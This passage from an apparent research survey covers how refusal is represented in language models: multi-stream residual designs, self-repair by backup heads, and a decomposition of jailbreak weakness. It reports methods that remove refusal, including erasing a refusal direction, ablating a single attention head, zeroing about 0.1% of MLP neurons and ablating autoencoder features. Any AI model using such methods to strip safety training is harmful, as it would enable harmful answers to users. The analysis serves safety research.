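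In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that unrestricted mixing made training unstable. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the product of the mixing matrices could amplify a signal about 3,000 times. To prevent this, they required the entries of $B_l$ to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to 1, so that every new stream starts as a weighted average of the old ones. With four streams, this added 6.7% to training time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes released models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters that use the method.

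One stream at one depth is no longer a cut, even if we take it at every position, because information can travel in the other three. All four together still are. Suppose each stream holds 4 units of the refusal direction and we erase it from one of them. If the next mixing step averages the streams equally, each ends up with 3 units, including the one we had cleaned. Erasing the direction from all four does last through the mixing. Write $b_{ij}$ for the entries of $B_l$ and $x_j$ for the streams. Then for any direction $r$,

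$$r \cdot \sum_j b_{ij}\, x_j = \sum_j b_{ij}\,(r \cdot x_j)$$

which is zero if every $r \cdot x_j$ is zero. Mixing can't recreate a direction that no stream contains, although a later layer can still write it again. In a 320-billion-parameter model with four streams, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, found that intervening on any one group of components that write to the streams had little effect on refusal, while intervening on all of them had a large one.

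Having four streams doesn't mean that a model uses them equally. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested this in a model they had trained themselves, with 781 million parameters, 36 layers and four streams. They set two streams to zero at one layer, then repeated the run with one of the two restored to its original value. The mixing matrices stayed fixed at their values from the undisturbed run. To measure the damage, they used KL divergence, which is zero if the next-token probabilities are unchanged and grows as they move away from the original. If $D_{ij}$ is the damage with streams $i$ and $j$ both missing, and $D_j$ the damage with only $j$ missing, then restoring $i$ recovers

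$$1 - \frac{D_j}{D_{ij}}$$

The averages over layers were as follows.

| Streams set to zero | Recovered by restoring the first | Recovered by restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are functionally redundant, because restoring either one recovers much of what is lost when both are removed. Streams 1 and 3 are less evenly matched. Their contents look similar, but restoring stream 3 recovers about 16 percentage points more than restoring stream 1. The team found no case in which neither stream helped alone but the two together did.

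I would be careful with the word "redundant".

For small disturbances, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the disturbance. If two streams push the output the same way by equal amounts, losing both does four times the damage of losing one, so restoring either recovers 75%, even if neither duplicates the other. The disturbances in this study were often too large for that rule to hold exactly, but recoveries of 75% and 81% are weak evidence of duplication. Two other streams stayed intact throughout, so the test didn't show that one stream was enough by itself. The model was small and lightly trained, and the study didn't test refusal.

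Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that the streams in other small four-stream models shared the work much less evenly. After the first few layers, one stream supplied most of what the layers read and received most of what they wrote. It also held most of the interpretable features the team found. The streams hardly mixed after that point. A model trained with mixing switched off in five out of every six places had a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 25.93, compared with 26.22 for the normal version. A model with four streams can therefore behave almost as if it had one. Giving the streams slightly different starting values reduced the imbalance.

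### Blocks that read old outputs directly

Attention residuals change the cut more. With this design, as *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out, the model stores the earlier outputs separately instead of summing them, and each layer reads its own weighted average of them:

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i$$

Here $v_0$ is the starting vector, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ are positive and sum to 1. The vector that enters one layer is no longer a cut, even at all positions, because later layers can read the stored outputs directly, so the cut has to include everything stored up to that depth. If the three-block model worked this way, erasing the refusal direction from block 3's input would leave it in the stored outputs of blocks 1 and 2, where the final step could still read it. Erasing it from each output before the model stores it would work, because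 a weighted average of vectors without the direction doesn't contain it.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses a reduced version, which stores one sum for every four transformer layers. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested how much a 0.6-billion-parameter model of this type relies on its stored sums. The model had to look up a value in a short list and choose among four answers, and it was right 54% of the time. When Javadov stopped layers from reading the starting vector directly, accuracy fell to 24%, about the level of guessing. Blocking the older stored sums lowered accuracy from 54% to 47%. Blocking the most recently completed sum made almost no difference, although it received about 9% of the weight. So this model relies on its long-range routes, but the weights alone aren't enough to tell which ones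 matter. The evidence comes from one small model and 200 artificial examples.

### Dividing a weakness among the parts

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) examines how much normalization, residual wiring, attention and MLPs each contribute to the weakness that jailbreaks exploit. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

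The paper treats the prompt's vectors as numbers that can change gradually. Let $g$ be the gradient of a score that rises as the model moves from refusing to answering. Some changes to the input alter the harmful meaning the model detects in the request. The paper removes the part of $g$ that lies along those changes and calls the remainder a refusal-escape direction, $R$. In two dimensions, if $g = (3, 4)$ and only the first coordinate affects the meaning, then $R = (0, 4)$. Moving along $R$ makes an answer more likely without changing what the request means.

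Chen and colleagues then trace the score back through the network with the chain rule. At a residual connection, the signal splits into a part that returns through the block and a part that returns around it. At each operation, some of the signal that was tied to harmful meaning can come loose from it. Carrying all these leaks back to the input and adding them up gives

$$R = S_{\text{norm}} + S_{\text{attn}} + S_{\text{mlp}} + S_{\text{res}} + S_{\text{end}}$$

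The last term comes from the part of the score that has no tie to harmful meaning even at the final layer.

The equation is exact, but it describes only very small changes around one input, and it depends on which directions the researcher chose to represent harmful meaning. A nonzero term doesn't mean that the operation causes a weakness. In the paper's baseline, the separate terms are nonzero but cancel out, so $R$ is zero. The equation also can't show whether a network without residual connections would be safer.

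The paper also proves a conditional trade-off between safety and usefulness. Under its smoothness assumptions, the residual, normalization and end terms are each either zero throughout a region of inputs or nonzero almost everywhere in it. If they are nonzero, attention and the MLPs have to cancel them. No single set of weights can cancel them exactly on harmful inputs and also behave as intended on harmless ones if the two jobs require different functions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that real models meet this condition. They also acknowledge that reducing $R$ without eliminating it might be enough in practice.

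They also measured the terms in five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using successful prompts from five known attack methods. The end term contributed most consistently to the shift from refusing to answering, while the contribution of residual wiring varied more. The escape direction accounted for nearly all of the shift, but the set-up may have made that likely, because it represented harmful meaning by a single direction in the space of all the prompt's numbers. A 20-token prompt with 4,096 numbers per token has 81,920 dimensions, and removing one of them will often leave a gradient almost unchanged. Using a single direction may also have inflated the end term. The measurements are therefore only tentative evidence about where the weakness comes from, and they don't single out residual wiring.

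## Why do later layers make up for an ablated part?

In trained language models, later blocks often react when an earlier one is ablated, and their reaction can offset much of the damage. Researchers call this self-repair, and the three-block example left it out. It makes refusal harder to locate, because a component that the model normally relies on can look unimportant when it is ablated.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

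Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across self-repair in *Interpretability in the Wild*, while studying how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 Small scores the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between their logits is 3.56.

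Three attention heads seemed to carry out the last step. At the final position, each attends to "Mary" and copies the name to the output, so the team called them name movers. To check for others, the team mean-ablated all three at once, using averages over similar sentences that mention three unrelated names, and the logit gap fell by only 5%.

After the ablation, other heads pushed the output toward "Mary". The team picked the eight with the largest direct influence and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight had closely resembled name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied "John".

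Some of the compensation came from heads that normally lower the right answer's logit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them in detail. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, this head attends to the word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers may predict "love" again, and the head lowers that logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In the sentence about the shop, the name movers predict "Mary", which also appears earlier, so the head lowers that logit too, though not by enough to change the answer. If the name movers are missing, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the head lowers its logit by less. This head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured in later heads.

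### Direct, total and compensatory effect

Suppose a component $c$ normally writes the vector $a$ to the residual stream, and an ablation replaces it with $\tilde{a}$. Let $y$ be the logit of the answer. The total effect of the ablation is the change in $y$ once everything downstream has reacted:

$$TE = y(c \text{ ablated, later components react}) - y(\text{intact})$$

The direct effect is the change in $y$ if every other component keeps writing what it wrote before:

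$$DE = y(c \text{ ablated, all else held fixed}) - y(\text{intact}) = w \cdot (\tilde{a} - a)$$

Here $w$ is the vector that converts a write at the last position into a change in the answer's logit. This second form holds the normalization divisor fixed. If a later component $j$ changes its write from $a_j$ to $a_j'$, we can add up all such changes to get the compensatory effect:

$$CE = \sum_{j \text{ after } c} w \cdot (a_j' - a_j)$$

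With the divisor fixed, $TE = DE + CE$. If the divisor is free to change, the total effect includes that change as well. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore define self-repair as everything that separates the total effect from the direct one:

$$\text{self-repair} = TE - DE$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, ablating it has a direct effect of $-0.5$. If the logit falls by only 0.2, then self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so the rest of the network has made up for 60% of the direct effect.

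We can't tell from this number what kind of reaction took place. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with two toy networks, and the table adds numbers to their examples.

| Network | Early component writes | Later component writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup, early component ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Erasure, intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, early component ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

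Both networks have a direct effect of −3, a compensatory effect of +3 and a total effect of zero. But in the backup network a spare component starts doing the ablated component's job, while in the erasure network the later component stops cancelling the early one's output because that output is gone. To tell the two networks apart, we have to look at what the later component was doing before the ablation.

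### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a much larger model, the 32-layer Chinchilla 7B from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they resample-ablated every attention and MLP block in turn and measured the logit of the token the intact model ranked highest.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a block was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the ablation removes both the block's own contribution to the answer and information that later blocks might need.

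Two reactions in later layers explained the difference. First, a later attention block raised the answer's logit more than it had before. When the team ablated the attention block in layer 18, for example, the one in layer 20 did this, while the other attention blocks hardly changed. The team named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Second, late MLP blocks, which often lower the preferred token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less because the ablation had already reduced the support for that token.

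Together the two reactions restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers. The compensation tracked the direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. At every layer past the 13th, the slope of the fit was less than one, so the compensation was smaller than the loss. Early blocks didn't fit the pattern. They had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they affect the logit mainly through later blocks.

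The mix of the two reactions changed with depth. Growth in attention mattered more after ablations in early layers, but by layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor. At layer 23, almost the entire response came from MLP blocks erasing less. So in the study's most regular case of self-repair, spare parts hardly took over at all, although the name "Hydra effect" suggests they do.

### Partial, noisy repair on ordinary text

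Experiments on names and facts test only narrow tasks, and removing an entire attention block is a large change. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single heads on ordinary text. They used a million tokens from the Pile for Pythia-1B and ran similar tests on other Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. Each head has a strong direct effect on only a few tokens, so they often analysed only the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest.

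Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was only partial, so ablating them still caused a small but noticeable loss. The self-repair was also very noisy. The network might compensate for an ablated head on one token but not on another, and sometimes it overcompensated and predicted the next token better without the head. For one head in Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect had no clear relation to the size of the damage. The researchers concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clean explanation.

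Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed it. Because Pythia's attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, no block comes after a last-layer head. Only the final normalization can react. Let $S$ be the divisor in the intact model and $S'$ the divisor after the ablation. The change in the logit is then

$$TE = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) y + \frac{S}{S'}\, DE$$

Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream usually shortens the stream vector, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and every remaining contribution gets slightly larger. Suppose the logit was 10, the direct effect is $-0.5$ and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The total effect is $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, which gives 0.19 of self-repair. This self-repair comes from the rescaling, which makes the model slightly more confident in whatever it already favoured, and not from another component replacing what the head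 did.

The result depends on the type of ablation. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, resample ablation shrank the divisor 91% of the time, mean ablation 99% and zero ablation 100%. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been helping to predict that token.

On average across many layers, normalization made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough indication. They had to limit each token's percentage to between 0% and 100% because the raw values were too extreme to average, and setting negative values to zero may have inflated the average.

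Researchers also traced MLP erasure to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron, reacting to the head, subtracts $0.7x$. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. They call this anti-erasure. A few neurons accounted for a large share of it. In one test on Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP block, the neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensated most varied from prompt to prompt. For one Pythia-160M head, no neuron ranked among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The few large contributions also don't add up exactly to the total, because many other neurons shifted slightly in both directions and their changes largely cancelled out.

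### Was the compensation there before the ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a common explanation, and that researchers missed it because they only compared an intact component with an ablated one. That comparison can't show whether a later component switches on when the earlier one fails or changes steadily as the earlier one's signal weakens, so they varied the signal in steps.

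Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The researchers measured the verdict margin, the gap between the average logits of the right and wrong verdict words. In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict.

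They then put every possible change to a core neuron on one scale. Let $a(x)$ be the neuron's value on a statement and $a(x')$ its value on the partner. Setting the neuron to some value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

Suppose a core neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Then $m = 3$ and $\Delta = -4$, and the doses for the true statement are as follows.

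| Neuron set to | Dose | What the change does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | Leaves the neuron as it was |
| 3 | 0 | Removes the difference between true and false |
| 1 | −1 | Gives it the value from the false partner |
| 0 | −1.5 | Pushes it past the false partner |

In this example, zero ablation gives the true statement a stronger signal for "false" than a false statement would produce, instead of removing the neuron's signal. On the false statement, the same ablation amounts to a change of +1.5, which strengthens the right answer.

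Mean ablation gives an average dose near zero if the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose can be far from zero for individual pairs. If the neuron has nearly the same value on both statements, $\Delta$ is tiny and the dose becomes large; in one case its magnitude reached 5.1. Resample ablation with statements from the same dataset gives a dose near +1 or near −1, depending on whether the replacement comes from a true or a false statement. This would account for some of the noise in earlier studies, since the researchers were unknowingly giving each prompt a different dose.

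At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron or attention direction $r$ contributed to the verdict. They swapped in the value that $r$ takes on the partner statement at the matching dose and recorded how far the margin fell. For doses between −1 and +1, the range of values that the core takes on real statements, the contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

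$\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes when the core carries no information about the answer, and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of its link to the core. $r$ is called a relay if $\gamma_r$ is positive, because it passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if $\gamma_r$ is negative, because it moves in the opposite direction to the core.

One Mistral neuron has $\text{own}_r = -0.39$ and $\gamma_r = -0.40$. According to the fitted line, it lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 when the core is neutral, and by practically nothing when the core has the opposite value. If we compared only the margin before and after an ablation, this neuron would appear to make up for part of the loss, when it is actually opposing the verdict less.

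The test covered 81 directions after the core that promote or suppress words about truth or falsity. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the counterweights were already opposing the core and that the ablation releases them, so the network doesn't recruit anything new when the core fails. The same neurons reacted in the same way in versions of the models without instruction training, so the links evidently form during the initial training on text. The weights alone partly predicted the strength of each link. The better a direction's input weights lined up with what the core writes, the larger $\gamma_r$ tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This alignment didn't predict whether the link would be positive or negative.

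They then applied the method to the name task in GPT-2 Small. They varied the signal from two of the name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. The responses of seven heads each fit a line with a negative slope, and they list five of these heads as backups. The copy-suppression head had the strongest link, seven times as strong as the next. Two other backup heads barely responded.

### How much does the counterweight account explain?

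A component can have a negative slope and still support the right answer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads in the name task. It was +0.57 with the name movers in place and +1.68 without them, so the backups were already helping before the ablation. "Released opposition" is a good description of the copy-suppression head, which does push the right name down. For the backups, it can only mean that the name movers were reducing the backups' contribution. This could happen because, as McDougall and colleagues had found, the backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it.

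The disagreement over recruitment is therefore partly about wording, since on both accounts a backup head's output changes because its input has changed. The accounts differ over how the output changes as the core's signal weakens. A switch would do nothing until the signal fell below some threshold, whereas a standing link would change its output a little with each reduction in the signal.

The measurements favour steady change, but they don't establish that the change is linear. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65–91% of the variance at two intermediate doses, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues report that a simple curve through the same three points predicted the results at those doses better. The 68 directions qualified by having a nonzero slope, so their responses need not be linear either. Averaging may also have hidden some thresholds. Each model's results combine several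 hundred pairs of statements, and if a component switched on at a different dose for each pair, the average would still change smoothly. Ahmad and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that some components are inactive until an ablation turns them on.

Ahmad and colleagues calculate that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the compensation, far below the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The lower figure comes from three neurons, one in each of three models, and from swapping the core's value instead of deleting it. A swap replaces the original write with another, so it doesn't necessarily shorten the stream vector. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result doesn't carry over to deletions. Their figure is also a share of a later neuron's change, while Rushing and Nanda's is a share of an ablated head's direct effect.

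None of this evidence concerns refusal. The four larger models were choosing between "true" and "false" at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that ablating the refusal direction releases similar counterweights, so a model may partly recover its refusals, but they didn't test this.

### Why would training produce self-repair?

Nobody ablates a model's heads in ordinary use, so keeping backup components just to compensate for ablation would waste capacity. Dropout, the random switching-off of parts during training, may strengthen self-repair, but it can't be necessary for it. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused the self-repair in GPT-2, which was trained with it. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though in a weaker form, in Pythia models trained without dropout.

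McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates might occasionally break a component, and that this "natural dropout" would favor redundancy as deliberate dropout does. They mention superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has separate directions for, as another possible explanation.

Self-repair could instead be a side effect of something useful in an intact model. Copy suppression is the best example. Models often predict that a recent word will come up again, and they can be overconfident about it. In GPT-2 Small, the copy-suppression head reduces this overconfidence and improves the model's predictions on ordinary text. A component that reduces confidence in a prediction will reduce it less when an ablation has already weakened that prediction. This would explain why such components exist without assuming that training prepared the network for damage. It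 doesn't fully explain how they form, and McDougall and colleagues say they don't know why models develop copy suppression.

The idea that layers keep improving a shared estimate, which Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, gives a similar explanation for backup heads. Several heads may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. The first one to do it also removes the signal in the stream that would trigger later heads to do it. If the first head is ablated, the signal remains and a later head responds to it.

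They found some support for this. When they took the stream that the name movers read and fed it straight to the backup heads, the backups started copying the name. The backups also copy names in other kinds of text, so they aren't just spares. When the team added a head's own output to its input, some heads contributed less, as they would if their output marked a job as done, but others contributed more, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in a text, didn't seem to be backed up, although this was an informal observation.

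These side-effect explanations seem more plausible than a mechanism learned specifically to compensate for damage, because each has some evidence from components that do useful work in intact models. They probably apply to different cases. Restraining overconfident predictions fits the MLP neurons and copy-suppression heads, and iterative inference fits the backup heads. Normalization's contribution needs no training-based explanation beyond the fact that the parts of the residual stream tend to agree.

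### What happens to a ranking by ablation

Researchers often rank components by how much damage ablating them does. Suppose head A adds 2.0 to a logit and later layers make up 80% of that when A is ablated, while head B adds 0.5 and nothing makes up for its removal. Ablating A lowers the logit by 0.4 and ablating B lowers it by 0.5, so B ranks above A even though A contributes four times as much.

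Ranking heads by single ablations can miss a backup head. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any method that examines components one at a time in the intact model. In the name task, ranking by single ablations places a randomly chosen known backup head above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

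Their own method measures each head's ablation effect twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. This put the backup first 94% of the time. When they removed other sets of three heads that did about as much damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method depends on researchers already knowing which heads to remove. It also detects only growing influence, so it would tend to give a low rank to a head that merely stops opposing the answer, because that head loses influence after the ablation. Tests on other behaviours gave weaker results. Across twelve of them, the correlation between the ranking and a direct measurement of repair averaged only 0.12.

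Ranking by direct effect avoids the reactions of later layers, but it counts a signal in full even when later neurons will mostly erase it, and it counts almost nothing for a head that mainly passes information to other heads. For example, it would rank the three name movers high but not the earlier heads that direct them to the right name.

Rushing and Nanda consider self-repair a fairly minor problem for researchers who only want to identify the important components. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a head that loses part of its measured effect to self-repair will often still be identified. The risk of missing a component is greatest for borderline components and for narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete. The name task was one of these narrow tasks. Wang and colleagues checked their final list of 26 heads by ablating subsets of it, both in the full model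 and in a version where only the listed heads were active. For subsets chosen to expose differences, the two versions could differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit gap, which showed that the list was still incomplete even though it included the backup heads.

Ablating components together reveals some effects that single ablations miss. In tests by Gong and colleagues, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A search for refusal heads that removes one head at a time could miss a group like this, as it would miss the two heads in the OR circuit, especially if refusal features also compensate for one another.

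## Does refusal survive the removal of the parts that seem to produce it?

Most of the self-repair experiments dealt with names, facts or true-or-false judgments. Researchers have applied the same tools to refusal, with results that seem to conflict. Some teams removed the attention heads that appeared to produce refusal and found that the model still refused, while others got a model to answer most harmful requests by switching off less than 1% of its neurons.

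### Six heads that could start a refusal

In 2023, researchers used activation patching to look for refusal heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model from Meta. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests that differed only in the object they asked how to make, and measured the gap between the logits of "Sorry" and "Sure". Then they copied residual stream vectors from harmful runs into harmless ones. As expected, the gap grew when they patched the object's name in early layers or the last token in late layers. It also grew when they patched a formatting token in the early and middle layers. That token is the same in every prompt, so attention must have carried the signal there.

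Six heads contributed most to this signal. Copying only their outputs into a harmless run made the model start refusing, though the refusals became explicit only when the researchers doubled the outputs. In one reply, the model declined to explain how to make a pie, saying that the recipe might promote unhealthy eating. The reply was still about a pie, so the patch had changed how the model assessed the request without changing what it identified as the topic.

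The researchers then suppressed the same six heads on harmful requests in two ways, and the model still refused strongly. They concluded that the heads could induce refusal but weren't necessary for it, and that other pathways must also trigger it. But when they averaged the signal that the heads write on harmful requests and subtracted it from the stream, refusal could disappear. Refusal evidently depended on that signal, even though it didn't require these particular heads to write it.

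### Removing heads and attention blocks

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested attention more exhaustively by zero-ablating each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time. No single ablation lowered the refusal rate. Removing a whole attention block from the middle of the network made no difference either. Faulty code that never changed the model would give the same result, so Kwon confirmed that the ablations altered the logits.

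Removing the first attention block, or all of them, brought the measured refusal rate to zero, but Kwon found that the outputs were strings of unrelated words. With all attention removed, the model produced the same string for every prompt, harmful or harmless.

A coarser check on Phi-3-medium (14 billion parameters) removed one attention block at a time and tested the model on 16 requests it normally refused. Only removing the first block made a clear difference. Refusal fell from 100% to 69%, and the text became more repetitive.

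Kwon didn't ablate MLP neurons and notes that they could still contain a compact mechanism. The refusal rate also misses any effect of a single ablation that is too small to change the reply. The sweep therefore shows that the model can refuse after losing any single head, but some heads may still contribute to refusal.

Removing 20 attention heads at once can leave refusal almost unchanged. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) ranked heads in Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma models by how much attention they paid to a safety prompt, then zeroed the outputs of the top 20. Before the ablation, the models refused 39, 49 and 50 of 50 harmful requests. Afterward, at most one refusal per model turned into compliance. Removing 20 random heads changed none. The ranking may partly explain the small effect, because a head can attend strongly to safety instructions without its output being necessary for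 refusal.

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports a very different result for Llama-2-7b-chat, in which suppressing six heads had failed. Ablating one head, which holds 0.006% of the parameters, raised the average attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests from 4% to 64%.

Two choices help explain the large effect. First, the researchers picked the head whose ablation most changed the model's output on a given request, so the test favoured heads the model relied on. The six heads were instead chosen because they could induce refusal. Second, the ablation flattened the chosen head's attention, so the head still wrote an average of everything it could read to the residual stream. This consistently did more damage than scaling down the head's contribution, which suggests that some of the effect came from what the altered head added. Even so,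 the result rules out any general claim that single heads don't matter for refusal.

### Features that stay silent until others are gone

A backup that is inactive in the intact model would be the most direct evidence of redundancy. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found what seem to be such backups while looking for causes of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

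They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a stream vector into learned directions called features. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ is how active it is, then

$$h = \sum_i z_i d_i + e$$

where $e$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Only a few of the $z_i$ are above zero at a time. To ablate a set $S$ of features, the researchers subtracted their contributions and left everything else alone:

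$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i$$

If a feature is silent, its $z_i$ is zero and ablating it changes nothing.

For each of 861 harmful prompts, the team began by collecting the features in each layer whose directions were closest to the refusal direction. They kept enlarging the collection until ablating all of it made the model comply or the search reached its limit. They used a classifier trained to recognize harmful replies to determine whether the model had complied.

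Next they pruned the collection. As a quick test of refusal, they used the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as Arditi and colleagues had done for Llama 3. They restored a random block of five features while the rest stayed ablated, and dropped the block if the probability of "I" hardly changed. They repeated this with three random seeds and kept only the features that survived every run.

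Across all prompts, this left 110 different features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma. Ablating them produced harmful answers to 70% of the prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. The paper lists success figures without ablation of 71 for Llama and 4 for Gemma, which are evidently numbers of prompts, or about 8% and 0.5%. As a control, the team ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen active features, which worked on no prompts in Llama and five in Gemma.

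They then checked whether the features they had labelled critical were active on these prompts. In Llama, 77 of the 110 features were inactive, as were 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. By the formula above, ablating an inactive feature should have no effect. But when the team left the inactive features out of the ablation, the number of successes fell to 372 prompts in Llama and 103 in Gemma, or 43% and 12% of the total.

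This happens because the ablation covers many layers. Removing an early feature changes the residual stream that later layers receive, which can activate a feature there that was previously inactive. In the simplest case, either of two features can cause refusal.

| Features ablated | Early feature | Later feature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | active | silent | refuses |
| Later one | active | silent | refuses |
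| Early one | removed | switches on | refuses |
| Both | removed | removed | answers |

Gong and colleagues proved that testing one part at a time in an intact model can't distinguish this kind of dormant backup from an irrelevant part. The backup also fits the conjecture from Ahmad and colleagues that a model may partly recover its refusals after an ablation.

To find more features that interact in this way, the team trained a factorization machine, a model that makes predictions from individual features and from pairs of them:

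$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, x_i x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, and $v_i$ is a short learned vector that determines how the feature combines with others. The method selected features whose vectors resembled those of the critical ones. In Llama, ablating only these features worked on 330 of 372 prompts, compared with 101 for features chosen by an ordinary linear model. But the factorization machine learned to predict whether a prompt was harmful, so a strong pairing means that two features together help predict harmfulness, not necessarily that one takes over from the other.

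In Llama, the new features and the original set seem to be largely successive steps in the same process, rather than independent routes. Ablating the new features switched off 12% of the active original features, on average, and reduced the activity of the rest by 81%. In Gemma, ablating the new features hardly affected the original ones and produced harmful answers to only eight prompts.

It is also unclear what the silent features do when they activate. In Llama, 74% of them activated at system tokens, nearly all of those at the marker that opens the text. The model computes each token's vector from only that token and the ones before it, so the vector at the first token contains no information about the request, and a feature that activates there can't be detecting harm in the request.

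Such a feature could still influence refusal, because every later token can attend to the first one. When the team forced these features on in Gemma and asked harmless questions, the model called meditation "potentially harmful", and at higher settings it refused to discuss meditation at all. Llama produced broken sentences containing the word "no". The evidence that these features promote refusal is therefore stronger for Gemma than for Llama, where they may just be reacting to the disruption of the residual stream.

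The features' labels don't establish their role in refusal either. Some concern harm or violence, but most concern programming constructs or punctuation. When human annotators judged which kinds of harm the Llama features related to, their judgments matched the features' actual activity only 13% of the time. Prakash and colleagues also cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts shared only about 30% of their features. The finding that joint ablation works better when it includes silent features is much better supported than any list of the features involved.

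### Ablating a thousandth of the neurons

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, compared each MLP neuron's average activity on harmful and harmless prompts. They selected the 0.1% with the largest differences (roughly 460 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B), leaving out neurons that are highly active on almost any text.

Setting the selected neurons to zero reduced refusal of 100 harmful requests from 90% to 34% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B. Refusal fell in all eight chat models tested, which had 1 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest drop was in Qwen2.5-3B, from 90% to 58%.

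The models otherwise seemed to work normally. Their average score on the MMLU knowledge test stayed within a point of the original, and their replies contained little repetition. For comparison, Herring and colleagues also subtracted a direction from the whole stream, which often made the text highly repetitive at full strength.

Herring and colleagues don't report what happens when they ablate the same number of random neurons, but they do compare the chat models with their pretrained base models. Ablating neurons selected in the same way had much less effect on the base models, but most of those rarely refused even before ablation.

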